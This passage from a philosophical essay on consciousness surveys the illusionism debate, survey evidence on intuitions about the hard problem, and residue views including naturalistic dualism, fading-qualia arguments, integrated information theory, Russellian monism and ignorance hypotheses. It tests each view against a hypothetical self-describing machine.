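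Kammerer (2021), in *How can you be so sure?*, argues that the argument from obviousness fails because its defenders cannot adequately support its crucial premise without begging the question. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, grants that the intuition is powerful but recommends not trusting it while we know so little about how the brain produces consciousness. That may be sensible advice for deciding what research to fund, but it is less clear that someone in pain can distrust the intuition.

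Neither side can do much to persuade the other. If the only evidence allowed is what an outside observer could record, the woman's conviction is the evidence and pain is one hypothesis about its cause. But if she can count the pain itself as evidence, feeling it is enough to refute strong illusionism. Chalmers says that the illusionist's side of this exchange is much more interesting, but that his own is right. The pain argument probably shows why hardly anyone who isn't already drawn to illusionism will accept it, but doesn't give illusionists a reason to abandon it.

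### Why this illusion would be so hard to give up

Illusionists still face the resistance problem, which is to explain why people give up their belief in the redness of tomatoes so much more easily than their belief in the qualities of their own experiences. In *Can you believe it?*, Kammerer calls this the illusion meta-problem and argues that illusionists have neglected it. He is sympathetic to illusionism, but thinks it has to explain, among other things, why it seems crazy.

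In *The illusion of conscious experience*, Kammerer argues that we have to explain both why we are so convinced that we have experiences and why we can barely imagine being wrong. He is as sure as he can be that he has two hands, yet he can easily suppose that he is hallucinating them. When he tries to suppose that he seems to be having an experience of red but isn't having one, he can't form a clear idea of what he is supposing. He therefore thinks it isn't enough to say that introspection is very persuasive and that we can't check it the way we can check the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion with a ruler.

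We can imagine some mistakes about experience. In an example Kammerer takes from other philosophers, students blindfold a fraternity recruit and tell him they are about to cut his throat with a razor. He feels something touch his neck and judges that he is in pain, then realises it was only an icicle. We can easily believe that he mistook a feeling of cold for pain, but it is much harder to believe that everything seemed to him exactly as it would in pain even though he felt no pain.

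Several of the mechanisms illusionists have proposed would explain only why we are strongly convinced that we have qualia. Kammerer makes this complaint about the theories of Graziano and Pereboom, which he otherwise finds among the most promising. Nicholas Humphrey's theory seems to have the same problem. He thinks the brain puts on a kind of magic show for itself, which evolution favoured because creatures that enjoy their sensations take more interest in staying alive. This might explain why we value our experiences so much, but we can value something greatly and still easily imagine that it isn't there.

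Kammerer's solution is that we have an innate theory of mind and knowledge that treats experiences as a special kind of evidence. Shlegeris programmed his software agent to reason that an illusion of experience would have to include the experience itself, so the idea that experience is an illusion seems to contradict itself.

Chalmers agrees that people often object to illusionism in this way. But he points out that we are just as resistant to the claim that nobody has any experiences, which doesn't use the concept of an illusion. Kammerer's explanation therefore accounts for at most part of the resistance. If illusionists could explain the rest, they could say that their theory predicts its own implausibility and that we should not hold this against it. They would still need independent reasons to believe the theory, since a theory isn't more likely to be true just because it explains why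 nobody believes it.

### How many people have the intuitions?

All these arguments presuppose that people have problem intuitions for a mechanism to explain. Chalmers assumes that these intuitions, or at least the psychological factors behind them, are widely shared. He says evidence could overturn this assumption, and in 2018 he knew of no experiments testing people's reactions to the zombie or Mary thought experiments.

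Whether people everywhere find experience hard to fit into the physical world matters more to some views than to others. Kammerer distinguishes illusionists, who think that introspection itself keeps making us seem conscious, from theoretical eliminativists, who think that belief in phenomenal consciousness is a mistake in reasoning. If children and adults in every culture had this difficulty, it would be unlikely to come from a mistake that philosophers had taught them. If only people who had taken a philosophy course had it, it would be unlikely to come from an illusion built into everyone's brain. Either result is compatible with realism, because having experiences does not require being puzzled by them.

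#### Robots that see red

In 2010, the philosophers Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery compared how philosophers and other people think about a robot's experiences. As Chalmers reports, ordinary people were much more willing to say that the robot saw red than that it felt pain. Sytsma and Machery concluded that most people have no single category for both seeing red and feeling pain, and so lack the concept of phenomenal consciousness that gives rise to the hard problem. They suggested that people instead connect experience with whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant.

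If they are right, accounts of the problem intuitions should not begin with colour. If a mechanism gave everyone a simple, puzzling quality of red, ordinary people should doubt that a robot can see red. Chalmers attributes the result to the ambiguity of ordinary words for mental states, which he had pointed out before the study. People may take a robot's "seeing red" to mean only that it detects red things, while "feeling pain" more naturally suggests an experience. He also thinks that a person can wonder whether your red is like hers without a general concept of experience. The study is good evidence that people don't use words for seeing as philosophers do, but the ambiguity makes it weaker evidence about what they find puzzling.

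#### What people think science can't explain

The psychologists Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo (2018) asked people whether science could explain various things the mind does, a question closer to the hard problem. People thought science would have more difficulty explaining those tied to subjective experience and to privileged access, the special way we know our own minds. Chalmers would expect roughly this result, and both illusionists and realists need to explain it.

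The finding still doesn't show that people believe in an explanatory gap. A person may think that science will struggle to explain grief because grief is complicated, or because scientists can't observe it directly, without thinking that a complete account of the brain would leave it out. To test whether people see the hard problem itself, researchers would have to ask them to suppose that every function has been explained, and then ask whether anything remains unexplained.

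#### Intuitive dualism

Other psychologists have studied whether people are natural dualists. Much of this work concerns beliefs about the self, such as whether a person could move into another body or survive death. Maciej Chudek and colleagues (2013) found cross-cultural evidence that such beliefs come from a more universal tendency rather than being learned from culture. But someone could believe in a soul that leaves the body without ever wondering why red looks as it does, so the result is better evidence that dualism is inborn than that the hard problem is.

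The psychologist Iris Berent has argued from her own experiments that the hard problem has partly psychological roots, in an intuitive dualism combined with a tendency to locate a person's essence in the body. She says people regard perceptions, such as seeing a colour, as closely tied to the body, and knowledge and beliefs as more ethereal. This complicates much of the debate about problem intuitions. Chalmers demands that a mechanism explain why sensations seem non-physical when beliefs do not, but if Berent is right, many people have nearly the opposite intuition.

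Illusionists could use her results to argue that our intuitions about minds come from biases that would operate whether or not dualism were true. This debunking argument would be based on an actual mechanism. But it would debunk only dualism and the authority of our intuitions about what is physical, because a person could lose all confidence in those intuitions and still be sure of having a toothache.

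#### Philosophers

The PhilPapers surveys show what professional philosophers think after reflection. Nearly 30 per cent rejected the hard problem in the 2020 survey, so those who do, including strong illusionists, are a minority but not a tiny one. In the earlier survey that Chalmers cites, 36 per cent said that zombies are conceivable but not possible, 16 per cent that they are inconceivable, and 23 per cent that they are possible (he writes "impossible", evidently a slip). The other 25 per cent were undecided or gave another answer.

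On those figures, 59 per cent found zombies at least conceivable, and fewer than half of these thought them possible. The coincidence argument therefore counts most against the view that zombies are possible, which about a quarter of philosophers held. The figures are poor evidence of whether the intuitions come from psychology that everyone shares, because people who find the mind puzzling may be more likely to become philosophers, and their training exposes them to the Mary and zombie thought experiments for years.

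Surveys also record people's conclusions, which may differ from their inclinations. A physicalist may often feel inclined to believe in the hard problem but reject it because the opposing arguments seem better. Chalmers suspects that this is true of many people who deny the intuitions, though he does not claim it is true of all of them. He also expects the thought that your green could be my red to be especially robust, and intuitions about Mary to be more common than intuitions about zombies. If experiments found people who had never felt any such inclination, even before hearing an argument, a mechanism common to all human brains could not fully explain why the rest of us do.

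## What the residue could be, if there is one

If the woman's experience of red is left over once science has explained everything her brain does, we still have to say what that experience is and how it relates to her neurons. Some people who believe it is left over propose new laws of nature, and others suspect that matter itself consists of experience. They also disagree about whether a machine that does everything we do and can print a perfect description of itself would be conscious.

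### New laws of nature

Chalmers calls his proposal naturalistic dualism. He treats experience as a basic feature of the world and proposes laws, as fundamental as those of physics, that link it to physical processes. This lets him accept the arguments about Mary and zombies without rejecting any finding of neuroscience.

In 1995 Chalmers suggested what the laws might look like. According to his principle of structural coherence, the structure of a person's experience mirrors the structure of the information her brain can use to guide what she does and says. According to his principle of organisational invariance, two systems with the same detailed organisation have the same experiences. He also suggested, more speculatively, that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect.

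The main problem for dualism is that experience may have no physical effects. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, then signals from a burnt finger already explain why the hand pulls away, whether or not it hurts. Some dualists accept this, as Jackson once did, and are called epiphenomenalists. Chalmers thinks their position is inelegant but coherent. We observe only that pain regularly comes before the movement, and we would observe the same if a brain state caused both. Evolution doesn't refute epiphenomenalism either, since natural selection could favour certain brains, and the laws linking brain states to experiences would produce the experiences that go with them. But the woman's experience of red would then not help cause her to say that she sees red, and it would seem to be luck that her words are true.

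Other dualists, called interactionists, deny that physics is complete. Chalmers thinks philosophers dismiss them too quickly, because quantum mechanics seems to leave room for the mind. On the standard formulation, an object can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as two different positions. Superpositions normally develop according to a deterministic rule, but when someone makes a measurement, the object ends up in just one of the states, at random. Physicists don't agree about what counts as a measurement, though an observation by a conscious person certainly does. Chalmers sketches a theory in which conscious states can never be in a superposition. When observing an object would otherwise put the observer's brain into a superposition, the observer has only one of the possible experiences, and the brain and the object end up in the states that match it. Theories in which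 superpositions collapse like this make very slightly different predictions from theories in which they don't, so physicists might one day be able to test the idea.

It is less clear that this would give experience the right kind of influence. Quantum mechanics gives the probability of each outcome. If experience leaves these probabilities unchanged, pain can't make the woman any more likely to pull her hand away than physics already makes her. If experience changes them, quantum mechanics makes false predictions about brains, and nobody has found any.

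On either version of dualism, the machine's description of itself would omit the laws that link its states to experience, because those are laws of nature, not part of its design. Researchers who had learned the laws from human beings could apply them to the description and work out what the machine experienced, but the description alone wouldn't be enough. If the machine's program determines everything it does, experience can't change the result, so interactionists have to say that such a machine has no experiences, that its experiences have no effect on what it does, or that it could never do everything we do.

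### Fading and dancing qualia

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, asks which machines the laws would cover. He specifies a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and how each component's state depends on the inputs and on the earlier states of the others. He argues that if a conscious person and a machine share this organisation, in enough detail to determine all their behaviour, the machine has exactly the same experiences as the person. He thinks we can conceive of such a machine without experience, just as we can conceive of zombies, and claims only that the actual laws of nature rule it out.

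The argument starts by supposing the opposite:

1. Robot has the same organisation as a conscious person, but it consists of silicon chips and has no experience.
2. Surgeons replace the person's neurons with chips, one at a time. Each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the neuron did, so the person's organisation and behaviour never change. By the end, the person is a copy of Robot.
3. Somewhere along the way, experience either vanishes suddenly or fades.
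4. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing a single neuron can switch off a whole field of experience. No fundamental law we know of contains such a jump.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series has faint experiences but insists that they are vivid.
6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so Robot probably has experiences after all.

Chalmers calls the person in the middle Joe. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He says his head is throbbing when he feels only a twinge. Joe reasons perfectly well, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and has no way of finding out. Some blind people make a mistake this large when they insist that they can see, but their reasoning is impaired.

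John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realises he is going blind but hears his own voice say, beyond his control, that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could correspond to this horrified thought, because the remaining neurons are working as before and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done.

If Robot is conscious, it might still see blue where the person sees red. To rule this out, Chalmers divides the series into ten stages, each of which replaces a tenth of the brain. Ten unnoticeable changes could not lead from red to blue, so at least one stage must make a difference big enough to notice. Surgeons install the chips for that stage beside the neurons they would replace, with a switch between the two circuits. Each time they flip the switch, the apple in front of the person changes from looking red to looking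 blue, or back. But the person, who is paying full attention, notices nothing, because the organisation is the same in both positions. Chalmers adds that if this were possible, our own qualia might be dancing right now, since the molecules in our brains are always changing.

Both arguments assume that a rational and attentive person can't be badly wrong about her own experience. Our evidence for this comes from people with brains made of neurons. Someone who doubts that silicon supports experience already thinks that Robot would claim to see red while experiencing nothing, and so has a reason to distrust the reports of Joe, who is half silicon. The doubter must accept that a thoughtful person could be hugely mistaken about his own headache, which is hard to believe but not contradictory. Chalmers himself claims only that the thought experiments show the alternatives to be implausible.

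The conclusion also doesn't guarantee that anyone could build Robot. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that it is consistent with the laws of nature allowing only neurons, glia (other cells of the nervous system) and similar materials to realise the right organisation. The conclusion also tells us little about present-day AI systems, whose organisation is very different from ours. *AI and Consciousness* reports that in 2023 Chalmers was about 25 per cent confident that AI would be conscious within a decade.

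A machine that can print a complete description of itself has an ability we lack, so its organisation isn't exactly the same as ours. But suppose Robot's makers put the description in an archive that Robot hasn't opened yet. Chalmers assumes that installing the spare circuit doesn't affect experience until someone flips the switch, and the unopened archive would be just as inactive. So if he is right, Robot sees red as we do. When it opens the archive, it can trace every step from the tomato to its own words. If the argument from structure and dynamics is sound, it still won't learn why those steps come with an experience of red.

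A type-A materialist thinks experience is nothing more than the right functions, so she can agree with Chalmers that Robot is conscious and needs no thought experiment to show it. They disagree only about whether the archive leaves anything unexplained.

### Experience as causal structure

Defenders of integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, reject organisational invariance. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, start from experience and ask what a physical system must be like to match it. They hold that every experience exists for the one who has it, is specific, forms a single whole, has definite borders and has a structure. They turn each of these features into a requirement on causes and effects. A conscious system must affect itself, in a specific way, as a whole that does not reduce to separate parts. Integrated information,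 written φ (phi), measures how irreducible the system is in this sense. Where several candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest φ is conscious. The causes and effects that the system's parts specify, and the ways these overlap, make up its cause-effect structure, which Tononi and Boly claim accounts for everything about what the experience is like.

The theory is attractive because it makes consciousness something researchers could measure. Its defenders use it to explain why only some parts of the brain matter for consciousness and why consciousness disappears in dreamless sleep. They also attribute the way space seems spread out before us to grid-like connections in the cortex. They are still working on colours and can't yet explain why red looks as it does. Someone could also ask why any cause-effect structure should feel like something, as Levine asked about C-fibres. Tononi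 and Boly reply that they start from experience and look for its physical counterpart, rather than trying to derive experience from physics. That may be a sensible way to do research, but it leaves Levine's question unanswered.

Two systems can do the same things but have different causal structures. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small networks that behave identically and pass through equivalent sequences of internal states but have different cause-effect structures. In a feed-forward network, signals travel from input to output and never loop back, so the network has no integrated information. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that such a network can still reproduce any input-output function.

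Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, apply the theory to a basic computer that stores its program in memory. The computer simulates another simple system and matches its function completely, but according to the theory the two are not alike in experience, whatever that function is. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that a computer would probably divide into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. An artificial brain with a causal structure very like ours would be conscious, so silicon itself isn't the obstacle.

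| System that behaves exactly as the woman does | Organisational invariance | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon hardware with a causal structure like her brain's | Same experiences | Experiences like hers |
| Conventional computer simulating her neurons | Same experiences, if the simulation preserves their causal organisation | Next to none |
| Feed-forward network | No verdict, because its organisation differs from hers | None |

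Chalmers has asked why conventional computers would not be conscious according to integrated information theory. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, the theory requires examining every subsystem and level of description, so some of those in a computer might well have integrated information. Defenders of the theory can accept this but deny that the computer has experiences like ours, because many tiny conscious parts would not form a single subject looking at a tomato.

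The fading-qualia argument also challenges integrated information theory. Chalmers extends the series by replacing neurons with tiny people, who gradually take over one another's jobs until one person does all the work, keeping written records of every neuron's state. This is roughly how a conventional computer simulates a brain, with a processor in place of the person and memory in place of the records. He concludes that the whole system would have experiences, though the person doing the work would not share them. A defender of the theory has to say that experience disappears somewhere along this series.

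That defender has a better answer than Chalmers allows for. Chalmers argues that smooth changes can't add up to a sudden jump, but they can if only the network with the highest φ among overlapping networks is conscious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large network has a φ of 10 and a smaller network within it has a φ of 8. If successive replacements gradually lower the large network's φ to 7.9 and leave the smaller one's unchanged, the large network suddenly stops being conscious and the smaller one becomes the subject of experience. Sudden disappearance is therefore less arbitrary on this theory than it first seems, although it is still very odd that the patient would go on chatting as though nothing had happened.

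In his paper on the meta-problem, Chalmers poses a broader challenge, asking anyone who proposes a basis for consciousness to show how that basis helps cause what we say and think about consciousness. Tononi and Boly describe introspection as "pinging", in which parts of the conscious system send signals through loops in the prefrontal cortex to other parts, and the strength of the response reflects the state of those other parts. This might well explain how the woman reports on her red. But a computer that simulated her brain would also simulate the pinging and produce the same report, with next to no experience.

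Critics have turned this into an objection called the unfolding argument. Researchers test theories of consciousness largely through what people report. If we can unfold a conscious network with loops into an unconscious feed-forward one that gives the same reports, no experiment of this kind could show that only the first is conscious. A defender can reply that we should test the theory on ourselves, since we know that we are conscious, and then use it to infer which other systems are. That is reasonable, but someone who accepts a rival theory can do the same and reach the opposite conclusion about computers.

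According to the theory, a conventional computer's program is not enough to establish whether the computer is conscious, because the same program could run on very different hardware. A complete description of its circuits would be enough, at least in principle. Oddly, a computer simulating a defender of the theory could therefore calculate from such a description that it had almost no experience, and still output, as the defender would, the claim that nothing is more certain than its own experience.

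### What matter is like in itself

Russellian monists also think that a description of what a system does leaves out something about what it is. They are named after Bertrand Russell, who observed in *The Analysis of Matter* that physics describes things only by their relations to one another and to us. Physicists say that a thing with mass resists acceleration, but they don't say what mass is in itself. Experience, on the other hand, seems to have a nature of its own and is hard to fit into physics. Russellian monists propose that experience, or something that underlies it, is the inner nature of matter. If even the most basic matter has experience, then panpsychism is true and there is something it is like to be an electron. More cautious monists say that the basic properties are only "protophenomenal", meaning that they make up experiences when combined in the right way but are not experiences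 themselves.

Chalmers thinks this may prove to be the best way to fit experience into nature. It leaves the laws of physics unchanged, and it gives experience a causal role, since the inner nature of matter underlies everything matter does. It also suggests that if Mary knew everything about the physical world, including this inner nature, she might know what red is like before she left the room.

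The combination problem is, according to Chalmers, easily the most serious problem for the view. William James illustrated it in 1890. If twelve men are each given one word of a twelve-word sentence, then however hard each man thinks of his word, nobody will be thinking of the whole sentence. Similarly, it is hard to see how the experiences of countless particles could add up to one woman's view of a smooth red tomato. Chalmers says we might sooner expect a jagged collection of separate spikes of experience. He also rejects the attempt to avoid the problem by making experience the inner nature of whole brain states instead of particles. If the particles already determine everything that happens, an inner nature that doesn't derive from theirs would have no effects, and the monist would be back to epiphenomenalism.

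Russellian monists who posit protophenomenal properties can avoid claiming that electrons have experiences, but we know nothing about these properties except that they would give rise to experience. Chalmers replies that this is mere ignorance, whereas we have a positive reason to think that structure and dynamics can't produce experience. He is right that ignorance doesn't refute the view, but it does mean that Russellian monists have so far described only the form an explanation would take.

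Integrated information theory includes a rule about which groups of things form a single subject, but a panpsychist who thinks our experience consists of smaller experiences can't simply adopt it. *Consciousness* (2014) shares the panpsychist idea that even some very simple systems may have a little experience, but denies that heaps of sand or groups of people have any. The rule also allows only one conscious system where several overlap, so while the woman is conscious, her neurons have no experiences of their own that could combine into hers.

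On the Russellian view, Robot's archive describes what its parts do but not what they are in themselves, and every physics textbook has the same gap. The electrons in a chip presumably have the same inner nature as those in a neuron, so Robot contains the ingredients of experience, but we don't know what makes them combine, which makes it hard to say whether Robot is conscious. *What Panpsychists Should Reject* argues that panpsychism is incompatible with organisational invariance. The two are at least in tension, because if experience depends on the nature of a system's parts, it is unclear why copying their organisation should be enough to copy the experience. A panpsychist who wants to use the fading-qualia argument needs a solution to the combination problem in which only organisation matters.

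### Ignorance about the physical world

Some philosophers think the gap is in our knowledge, but not in our self-knowledge. Daniel Stoljar, in *Ignorance and Imagination* (2006), proposes that experience depends on a kind of truth that we don't know and that isn't itself about experience. He imagines slugs living on a mosaic of triangles and pie-shaped pieces. They have one sense that detects triangles and another that detects circles, but they can't detect the pie-shaped pieces that make up the circles. A slug that noticed that no arrangement of triangles makes a circle might wrongly conclude that circles are a basic feature of its world.

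If we are like the slugs, the arguments about Mary and zombies fail. Mary did not know everything relevant when she was in her room, and when we seem to conceive of a zombie, we have omitted truths that would rule it out. Stoljar doesn't need to say what these truths are, which makes his hypothesis hard to refute, but it also means the hypothesis explains very little. It gives us a reason not to infer dualism from the gap, but we can't use it to explain why red looks as it does or to work out what research would help.

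Colin McGinn is more pessimistic, and argued in 1989 that some property of the brain explains consciousness but that human minds can't grasp it. Introspection shows us experience but not the brain, and perception shows us the brain but not experience, so neither reveals the property that connects them. Chalmers objects that we might still infer what the property is, as the best explanation of both the experience we introspect and the physical structure we perceive. McGinn's claim is therefore hard to establish, since we may be able to work out what we can't perceive or introspect.

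Nagel had already suggested that we may be like the early Greek philosophers, who could not have understood how matter could be energy because they lacked the concepts. Chalmers poses a dilemma for this idea. If the missing truths are about more structure and dynamics, they will leave experience as puzzling as before. If they are about something else, then the physical world has a side that physics does not describe, which is something like Russellian monism. He thinks McGinn ends up with this view, and he lists an earlier paper by Stoljar as a version of it. A defender of the ignorance hypothesis can question the first half of the dilemma, since someone who lacks the concepts for a future science may be a poor judge of what it could explain.

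These positions make the choice between a gap and a residue less clear. Stoljar and McGinn agree with the knowledge-gap view that the mystery comes from our ignorance, and that a better-informed mind might not find experience mysterious. But they also agree with the residue view that experience is real and that nothing we now know about structure and function explains it. Even Russellian monists can call themselves physicalists if "physical" covers the inner nature of matter as well as its behaviour, and Chalmers treats that as mostly a question of terminology. The views still differ on where to look for an explanation. On the knowledge-gap view, the woman's puzzlement comes from the way her brain represents itself, and a study of her self-model should explain it. If Stoljar is right, that study could succeed completely and still leave out what we most need to know, which concerns what her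 brain is made of or how that matter is put together.

Robot's archive could likewise be perfect by the standards of present science and still lack the truths that would explain its experience, because its engineers did not know them. More access to its own registers would not help, though better physics or neuroscience might. But McGinn's limit applies to human minds, so if he is right, a machine with a different kind of mind might understand exactly why it was conscious and yet be unable to explain it to us.
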